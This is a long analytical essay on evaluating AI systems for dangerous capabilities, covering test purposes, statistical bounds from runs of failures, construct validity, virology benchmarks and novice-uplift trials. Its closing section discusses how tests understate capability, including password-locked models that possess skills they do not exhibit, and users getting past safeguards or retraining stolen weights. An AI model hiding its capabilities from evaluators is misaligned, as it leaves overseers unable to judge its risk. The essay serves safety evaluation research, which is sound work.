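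### Four purposes

Evaluators may want to rule a capability out, rule it in, get early warning of it, or track how it develops. These purposes call for different evidence.

A single observed success can be enough to show that a system has a capability because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out, it proves that the system can do at least that much. The evaluator has to check that the success was real, since the system may have memorised the answer or exploited a fault in the scoring. The task also has to be close enough to the harm that success at the task implies the ability to cause the harm.

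Ruling out a capability takes much more evidence. The evaluator needs to see the system fail repeatedly on tasks no harder than the real activity while performing at its best, the two conditions on which Righetti's argument depends. She also needs a margin for tools that people may later build around the system. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that it is difficult to exclude danger from such additions even for GPT-2, a weak system from 2019. This possibility matters less the further a system falls below the threshold.

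An early warning must come soon enough for the developer to act on it. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses evaluations this way, to detect when a system is approaching a capability threshold. The evaluator therefore needs tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity and that systems master before it. Suppose the length of hacking task a system can complete doubles every four months, and testers measure it every six. Between tests, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, so the alert would have to be set at roughly a third of the dangerous length. If the developer also needed three months to build safeguards, the factor would be 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, and the alert would have to be set at about a fifth.

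*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a theoretical model to study how to build such a warning system. It recommends dividing effort between tests of more severe abilities and tests of abilities near what the best systems can currently do. This lets testers track progress and limits how late they notice that a system has crossed a threshold. The study also notes that competition between developers can stop them from acting on a good warning, a problem that no test can solve.

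To track a trend, an evaluator needs comparable results over time and tests that are neither so easy that every system passes nor so hard that none does. The need for comparable results can conflict with finding the most a system can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always stay the same, but how strictly to standardise prompts depends on the goal. Fixed prompts make it easier to compare systems, while prompts adapted to each system give a better estimate of its full ability. An evaluator who needs both can run the test once with fixed prompts and once with adapted ones.

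The hacking test HonestCyberEval illustrates how much a test's usefulness depends on its purpose. Its makers plant flaws in open-source software and show the AI system the sections of code that contain them. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that failure on this test is informative but success is only a weak sign of risk. This is because a system that cannot exploit a flaw even when shown where to look is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, while one that succeeds may still need the hint.

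HonestCyberEval can therefore help rule out the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, but it is nearly useless for showing that a system has it. It could give early warning, because a system will probably learn to exploit flaws that others have located before it can locate them itself. It could also track progress until most systems passed it, after which it would no longer distinguish between them. By contrast, Astra's success in OpenAI's work on the hardened browser showed that it had the ability, but a failure would have given little evidence about whether Astra could break into ordinary business software.

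### How the costs of error set the standard

The higher the stakes, the more likely a tool must be to succeed before it counts as adequate. Lusk and Elliott trace this idea to a 1953 argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner, who imagined a manufacturer checking a sample of belt buckles for defects. The manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a batch is sound if the buckles are for seat belts than if they are for trousers, because a mistake would be more serious.

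Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that this makes it unclear what it means to accept a hypothesis. The same statement about the safety of a polio vaccine might be certain enough for a vet treating a monkey but too uncertain for a doctor treating a child. A scientist would then have to accept and reject it at once. Lusk and Elliott avoid this problem by including the purpose in the statement being tested. "The evidence that the vaccine is safe is adequate for treating monkeys" can be true while "the evidence is adequate for treating children" is false. Evidence about an AI system can likewise be adequate for one decision and inadequate for another, as OpenAI's separate decisions about Astra showed.

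The rule is easy to state with numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, after taking all the evidence into account, including any failures in tests. Let *L* be the cost of a wrongful release divided by the cost of a needless delay. If a needless delay costs 1, releasing the system has an expected cost of *pL* and delaying it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Release is justified only if

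*pL* < 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* < 1/(*L* + 1).

If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a needless delay, release is justified only when the probability of danger is below 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 5 times as bad, the limit is 1/6, or about 17%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same rule to work out how strong the evidence from a test must be.

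The list of options also affects the limit. Suppose the developer facing odds of 50 to 1 can also offer the system only to vetted customers. The loss from this would be 0.3 if the system is safe, since most customers must wait, and 5 if it is dangerous, since the vetting stops most of the harm. Full release is then best only when the probability of danger is below about 0.7%. Restricted access is best from there up to about 12%, and delay is best above that. A 1% chance of danger would justify full release if delay were the only alternative, but not when restricted access is also possible. A purpose statement that leaves out a realistic option can therefore set the wrong standard of evidence.

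A developer that declines to state how much worse a wrongful release would be than a needless delay still reveals something about that ratio when it acts. If it believes there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous and releases it anyway, it is acting as though a wrongful release were at most nine times as bad as a needless delay. Stating the ratio lets others object to it, including the people who would be harmed. Many people will still object to putting a price on a catastrophe. Srivastava's method, for instance, does not convert harms such as loss of life into money to add them to financial losses, and it lets an organisation prohibit some outcomes whatever the business benefit.

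A similar problem arises in the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" without saying what level that is. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that setting any such level means judging how much harm is tolerable. Software that replaces a dermatologist's skin cancer check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, but software that only supplements visits to a family doctor might be useful with lower accuracy. They also point out that a program that never diagnosed melanoma could be right more than 99% of the time, because the disease is rare. Likewise, a capability evaluation that declared every AI system safe would have a good record until it was used on a dangerous one.

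Speed can also count towards adequacy. Lusk and Elliott discuss a fast method of assessing chemicals that California tried. It made slightly more errors of both kinds than the standard method, but the standard method was so slow that toxic chemicals stayed on the market while awaiting assessment. The fast method may therefore have protected people better. This reasoning applies to AI systems already in use, whether inside or outside a company. It is weaker for an unreleased system, because the developer can keep it off the market until the slower test is finished. A faster test would then shorten the delay but not prevent harm in the meantime.

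### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose a system attempts a dangerous task 30 times in testing and never succeeds. Its true success rate may still be above zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning against treating an observed rate of zero as the true rate, a mistake doctors can make when a small trial of a treatment produces no complications.

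The usual remedy is to calculate an upper bound. If the system succeeds with probability *r* on each try, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 tries, the bound is about 9.5%. A system with a higher success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 30. The probability that the system's success rate is below the bound also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. For larger samples, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

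To exclude a given rate *r*, the testers can solve the formula for the number of consecutive failures they need, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) does in a rule for when to stop sampling. That number is log(0.05)/log(1 − *r*), rounded up. For a rate of 1%, it is 299.

Even 1% may be too high. An attacker who tries 100 times with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tests.

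| Failures in a row, with no success | Upper bound on the success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that this attacker's chance of success is below 5%, the testers would need about 58 failed tries for every try the attacker could make. Thirty tries can be adequate for showing that a system is unreliable at a task but far from adequate for showing that a persistent attacker could not use it for that task.

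A stricter test also raises more false alarms. Suppose the developer will release a system only if the system fails 299 times in a row, to rule out a success rate of 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would meet this condition only about 22% of the time. If needless delay is a serious concern, the developer should run more tries and allow a few successes, which would better distinguish the two rates.

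All these figures assume that the tries are independent and that the chance of success is the same each time, which is often untrue of real tests. Thirty attempts to break into one program mostly show whether the system can break into that program, and they show less about programs in general than one attempt at each of 30 would. Kaur gives a rough correction for tests made up of groups of similar tasks. It divides the number of tries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 tries count as about 157 independent tries, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

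Testers also have to decide what counts as one attempt. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a system 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt and must start from scratch to make a second. Kaur's example of unclear counting is Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate what share of prompts produced such a response, but not what share of all responses were worse than a refusal, which matters more for estimating what users will receive.

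The attacker's 63% also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose a system can break into one company's network every time and 99 others never. Its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who keeps trying one of the 99 will never succeed, while an attacker who can try all 100 is certain to succeed once. The purpose statement therefore needs to specify whether the attacker wants a particular target or would accept any.

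Testing every case soon becomes impractical for very rare events. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 299,572 failures in a row, and Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such harms. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. The researchers estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful response and found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast the results of up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that the trend continues, so it would be less reliable if attackers found a new kind of query.

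### How much testing is proportionate?

European Union law requires a regulator's measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced, so a regulator cannot respond to these numbers by demanding more tests of everything. Mougan and colleagues explain how this principle could apply to AI evaluations, drawing on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office held with outside experts.

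An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. They suggest four criteria:

- *Realistic:* it reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and unusual system settings.
- *Sensitive:* it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither too easy nor too hard.
- *Specific:* it tests abilities that matter to the risk in question.
- *Rigorous:* it follows the standards of measurement science.

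How far an evaluation must meet each criterion depends partly on which of the four purposes it serves. Sensitivity matters most for tracking a trend, and realism for ruling a capability in. To rule a capability out, an evaluator may do better with a deliberately less realistic test, as long as the differences make it easier, as they do in HonestCyberEval.

An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as informative and less burdensome. Mougan and colleagues compare HonestCyberEval with two more demanding hacking tests. BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but evaluators have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym includes more software flaws, of more kinds, which gives stronger statistical support, but it appears to be the most expensive. Each test can provide information that the others cannot provide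 with less burden, so each may be necessary for some decision. The tests are hard to compare because they can be informative in different ways. Where the evidence is unclear, someone has to judge whether the difference between two tests matters for the risk at hand.

The last requirement, balance, means that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Mougan and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first, then BountyBench or CyberGym if the system did well or other evidence pointed to a higher risk. Assessing the burden would include considering the developer's size and how far it had caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that had allowed only two weeks for testing would have a weak argument that a three-week test was excessive.

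Testing in stages saves money, but if the cheap first test wrongly clears a system, nobody runs the expensive one. The first test should therefore be much easier than the dangerous activity, and evaluators should stop there only when the system fails clearly. Mougan and colleagues similarly require the failure to be convincing and unambiguous. They add that EU law also requires precaution, which is a strong reason to keep testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

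## Checking that the test measures the capability at issue

A purpose statement names something people might do with an AI system, such as make a biological weapon, but a test produces only a score. Before anyone uses the score in a decision, the evaluator has to explain why it is evidence about what people might do. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reasoning ability, which they call *constructs*. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three influential theories of what makes a test of a construct valid and asks which suits AI systems.

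### Theories of construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a web of relations to other things, which they called a nomological network. In one leading theory of human abilities, for example, people who reason well can usually continue a sequence of numbers and tend to have good working memory, while reasoning should have little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores follow this pattern. They should rise and fall with scores for working memory (convergent evidence) but not with scores for emotional intelligence (discriminant evidence). If a company uses the reasoning scores to choose an AI system to fill in tax forms, the scores should also predict which systems do that well (criterion evidence).

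Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane focused on the conclusions people draw from test scores. In their view, an evaluator validates a particular interpretation or use of the scores by setting out the evidence and assumptions that lead to it. For example, a written driving test might support the conclusion that someone knows the road signs but not that they can drive.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2004, requiring that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in it make the liquid rise or fall.

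Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's standard is too demanding for tests of AI. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it, and researchers who study the insides of these systems have mostly traced narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane avoid that problem, but they offer little help in defining a word like "reasoning". Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network for current research. Such a network is also easier to build for AI than for people, since one system can take any number of tests.

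Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben agrees that correlations do not prove a causal link, but replies that a causal link would produce them, so a valid test should at least show the right correlations. If it does not, either the test or the theory behind the network could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually doubt the test first, because benchmark designers have only begun to adopt rigorous methods of validation.

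Messick and Kane's theory fits best for judging whether an evaluation is adequate for a decision. Their argument runs from the score to its use, and a judgement of adequacy has to cover the same steps. Critics complain that including the consequences of using a score makes validity too broad, but a decision about releasing an AI system depends on those consequences anyway. The theory also suits capability thresholds, which tend to describe outcomes. Anthropic's first threshold is whether a system can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon, and an evaluator can investigate that without a theory of what virological talent is. Kane accepts that conclusions about abstract constructs usually need a network, so an evaluator testing for something less concrete, such as a tendency to deceive, may have to build one. Freiesleben says that the network account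 would benefit from Messick and Kane's ideas once attention turns to the legal or ethical implications of scores. Those implications already matter for dangerous capability evaluations, because developers base release decisions on them.

The other two theories still provide useful checks. Correlations with independent tests can support one step of the argument. Borsboom's condition prompts the evaluator to ask whether the score came from the ability or from something else, such as memorised answers. The main weakness of Messick and Kane's approach is that a developer can leave an awkward assumption out of the argument, and the theory doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice.

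### How well AI benchmarks hold up

Many makers of AI benchmarks do little to show that their tests are valid. In *Measuring what matters* (2025), Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Roughly half tested something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition of it. Designers gave reasons to think that their benchmark measured what it should in only about half of cases. In 38% of cases they had reused existing benchmarks or exams, so AI systems may have seen the answers in training. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing systems, so in the other cases one system may have beaten another by chance. The review covers published research benchmarks, and a developer's private tests for dangerous capabilities could be better or worse.

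In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope, and would generalise beyond the experiment. No study received a high rating for generalising. Studies of whether systems know facts about themselves were especially hard to interpret, because a system might have memorised those facts. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to responsibly run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties.

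Other researchers have tried to measure validity statistically, in the spirit of Cronbach and Meehl. They use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that applying it directly to a public leaderboard of AI systems produced one dominant factor, which seemed to reflect mainly the size of the system. Kearns proposed a model in which size affects a system's abilities and the abilities then affect its scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and did not produce the dominant factor. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods that treat scores as error-free. Given the effect of size, a new virology test may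 agree with an old one simply because larger systems do better on both.

In *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), Zhu examined whether benchmarks of economically valuable work measure anything that a general index of ability does not. Zhu applied two standard checks to the same scores and got opposite answers. The scores came from a July 2026 leaderboard with 421 configurations of AI systems and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

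In the structural check, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, a single factor was enough for all twelve benchmarks. The predictive check hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a simple average or three factors. The three factors explained 81% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for the average, and reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

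Zhu argues that neither check is faulty, because a sample of 96 is small for detecting a second factor but large enough to reveal a slight gain in prediction. The gain appears with the linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reverses with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the result does not show that economic work is a separate ability. Zhu recommends running both checks and stating which one supports a claim of validity.

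Both checks use only scores from the leaderboard, so they cannot show whether a high-scoring system does paid work well. The same limit applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. Even if biology tests correlate with one another in sensible ways, the evaluator still needs evidence from outside the tests about what people can do with the system.

### Writing out the argument

Even the step from a score to an ability within the test needs support. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what a score depends on. In simplified form,

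*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*,

where *Y* is the score and *θ* is the system's ability. The other terms are the prompts and tools (*p*), the computing budget (*r*), the judge or scoring rule (*j*) and random error (*ε*). The function *h* depends on the version of the benchmark. A score can therefore change when the ability has not, and nobody can interpret it without a record of the other terms.

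To apply Messick and Kane's approach, the evaluator lists every link between the score and the real-world ability named in the purpose statement, notes what would break each link, and looks for evidence on whether it holds. Some of this evidence comes from the design of the test, such as who wrote the questions and what they cover. The rest, including evidence from Parker's direct and indirect tests, comes from performance outside the test. The table applies this approach to the claim that a high score on virology questions shows that an AI system could help a novice make a biological weapon.

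| Link | What would break it | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects skill at questions of this kind | The system memorised the answers, or the answer key is wrong | Results on new, unpublished questions; experts' checks of the key |
| The questions cover the practical knowledge that the work requires | They leave out important topics, or skills such as reading images | Experts' reviews of the coverage; scores on independently written tests |
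| A novice can get this knowledge out of the system | The novice doesn't know what to ask, or can't recognise a wrong answer | Trials of novices on written tasks |
| A novice who has the knowledge succeeds in the laboratory | The work depends on hands-on skill | Trials of novices in a laboratory |
| Success in the trial means that a real attacker could cause the harm | The attack has further steps, or the attacker differs from the participants | Comparison of the trial with the threat; no direct test is acceptable |

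A high score shows danger only if all five links hold, so the evaluator should spend most of her effort on the weakest one. Writing another hundred excellent questions, for example, would not show whether novices can use the answers.

Interpreting a low score requires a separate argument, such as Righetti's inference from failure to safety. That inference holds even if the questions leave out hands-on skill, because a novice would also need the knowledge being tested, but it fails if the questions cover obscure facts that an attacker doesn't need.

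### Expert-level scores on virology questions

Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists statements, and the test-taker must identify every true one. A random guesser would succeed one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten. This format helps explain why expert virologists average only about 22%.

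*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the best AI system outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) identifies the system as OpenAI's o3. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes a similar trend on a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. AI systems first passed that level in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%.

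"Better than experts" means better than experts under the conditions of the test. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. A virologist who had a week and could call colleagues might do much better. Costa recommends giving people and AI systems matching tools and time.

Evaluators also sometimes use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, covers only the 107 questions that need no images, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. Leaving out the image questions matters for the second link in the table, because someone whose experiment has failed may need help interpreting what they see.

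With these reservations, the scores are good evidence for the first two links. They are not evidence for the last three, which depend on the person using the system.

### Trials of novices

Three trials published in 2026 tested the links that involve people. Zhang and colleagues studied 57 biology novices, who worked with AI or with the internet alone. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the question sets, alternating between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task under one condition.

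*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, led from Amazon, in which 527 non-experts, 139 of them working on biology, wrote plans for imaginary attacks. One group used an unreleased AI system from the start, another had only ordinary web search, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

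*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without technical instruction. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. The AI group could use the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

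| Trial | AI systems | Measure | With AI | Without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | First half of 2025 | Accuracy | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Virology Capabilities Test | First half of 2025 | Average score | 27.7% | 5.1% | Experts scored 22.2% |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | Unnamed, before release | Experts' grades for written plans | 94 plans | 90 people before any AI use | No material uplift |
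| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Completion of all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The last column includes both odds ratios and risk ratios. An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, while a risk ratio compares the chances of success. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% accuracy is about 3.4 times 5% accuracy.

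The difference between a ratio of odds and a ratio of probabilities grows when success is common. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". If 20% of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with it, making success only 2.7 times as likely.

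*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written studies with those from laboratory studies. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure.

### What the written trials add

Zhang and colleagues' results support the third link, that novices can get the knowledge out of an AI system. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI outscored the experts, and 89.6% of the novices gave no sign of difficulty getting past the systems' safeguards. However, the results for the question sets come from just ten people, so a few unusually good or bad users could have shifted them.

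The users also failed to get much of the AI systems' knowledge. On a molecular biology test, the best AI system alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. On one long virology task, novices with AI did no better than those without it (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left the AI less to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the comparison is weak.

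Gupta and colleagues' trial shows why the quality of an AI system's output is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as showing expert-level instruction, almost double the 10% criterion the researchers had set. Yet the plans written with AI were not materially better overall than those written without it.

An improvement counted as "materially better" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, equaled at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones. A rule this strict makes a positive finding convincing, such as the same trial's finding of material uplift for radiological weapons. But it makes a negative finding less informative, because a system that helped people only to write new plans would fail it.

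### What happened in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting 19% of people to complete the three core tasks without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In the trial, nine of the 153 participants completed all three tasks, five without AI and four with it.

With so few successes, the main comparison is very imprecise. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with this success rate had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual two-sided test.

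The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, describes the results as suggesting a positive trend.

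To use more of the data, the researchers also combined results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper end happens to match that of the main comparison. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it is the trial's best evidence against a very large effect.

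### Do the question sets overstate the danger?

These results could mean that expert-level scores greatly exaggerate what novices can do with AI. Hong and colleagues chose AI systems, including o3, that scored well on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks, so the age of the systems cannot explain the gap between the scores and the laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In one task, participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the AI systems often recommended the wrong materials.

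The participants' own opinions are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

On the opposite reading, the trials were too small, too early or too dependent on unskilled users to rule anything out. Participants in the laboratory had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the systems could have interpreted photographs of their experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI systems working alone often beat the novices they were assisting, which also suggests that better users would have got more out of them. Attackers could be better users, since they might have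 scientific training, more than eight weeks, or tools that other people had built around the system.

Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. This counts against the idea that novices simply needed to use it more. But people may turn to AI most when they are struggling, so heavy use could partly be a sign of difficulty.

The second reading has become more plausible over time. By December 2026, the systems in the laboratory trial were more than a year old, and AI developers had released several stronger generations. This is a recurring problem. Gupta and colleagues note that RAND, a research organisation, found no significant effect on attack plans in a study of 15 teams, but that the study used systems from the summer of 2023.

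The laboratory trial is good evidence against inferring a large uplift for novices in mid-2025 from an expert-level score. It is much weaker evidence that there was no uplift. To rule uplift out, an evaluator would have to state in advance the largest increase that would be harmless, then check that the whole interval lay below it. The combined estimate's interval has an upper end of 2.62, so it would pass if a tripling of novices' success at a typical task were tolerable, but not if only a 50% increase were. A result that is "not statistically significant" does not rule uplift out, because a very small trial will seldom find a significant effect of any size.

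UK AISI has other evidence that may favour the second reading. Transformer quotes the institute's finding, from internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with help from AI. Without a comparison group, such successes would not show how much AI helped. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the people without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected novices to find difficult.

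### What each result supports

A developer deciding whether to add safeguards can act on the question sets and written trials alone, because safeguards are reversible and the evidence is strong enough to make serious uplift plausible. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections partly because of trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons.

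Low scores on question sets can also justify releasing a weak system without special safeguards, but the leading systems now outscore experts. METR observes that developers used to rely on below-expert scores to help rule out risks, but can no longer do so on most biology benchmarks.

The laboratory trial does not fill that gap. To release a current system without biological safeguards, a developer would need to show that the system does not "significantly help" people with basic training, in the words of Anthropic's threshold. Doubling their success rate would surely count as significant help, and the trial could not rule out a doubling even for the systems of mid-2025.

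Governments deciding how much to spend on biological defences, or how urgently to regulate, can use the trial differently, because they need a reasonable estimate of the present risk rather than proof that there is none. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, says the result led several people to lower their estimates somewhat and settled a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the result and one another's predictions. The forecasters also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

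A laboratory trial before every release would be impractical. This one took four people more than a year, and four new frontier systems came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading set of biology questions. METR's author therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check how to interpret the quicker tests, and relying on those tests in between. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse by tightening safeguards if a later trial shows more danger than expected. A developer that publishes a system's weights cannot tighten safeguards afterward, so it would need to run the trial before release.

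None of these trials can show whether a system meets Anthropic's second threshold, which concerns well-funded teams developing new weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that evaluators should report uplift separately for each kind of user. A skilled team may gain proportionally less than a novice because it starts from a higher level, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms if the team already has specialists, equipment and private data. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new.

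## Estimating how far the test understates capability

Righetti's inference that a system is safe because it failed a test holds only if the testers got the system to perform at its best, and they can seldom be sure they did. A system that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, or with a better tool or more time. Failing a test is therefore weak evidence on its own that the system lacks the ability.

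In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A system exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it does not supply the ability itself, so it may ask the system to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French-English dictionary. Testers see only what the system exhibits. To show that it does not possess a capability, they would have to show that no reasonable prompt would elicit it, including prompts nobody has thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

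### A gap for each kind of user

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a system and what a capable, motivated user could draw out:

gap for user *u* = best score that *u* could reach − score in the test.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly recommends that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. How far a test understates capability depends on the user, and for some users it can overstate it. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices using AI did worse on a molecular biology test than the best AI system did alone, so the system's own score overstated what they could do with it.

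The gap also depends on how much access the user has to the system. Someone who uses it through a developer's interface can write new prompts and attach other software, but has to get past refusals and monitoring. Someone who has the weights, whether by theft or because the developer published them, can retrain the system in private. Customers of a developer that sells retraining as a service fall somewhere in between.

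| Source of the gap | User behind an interface | User with the weights | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
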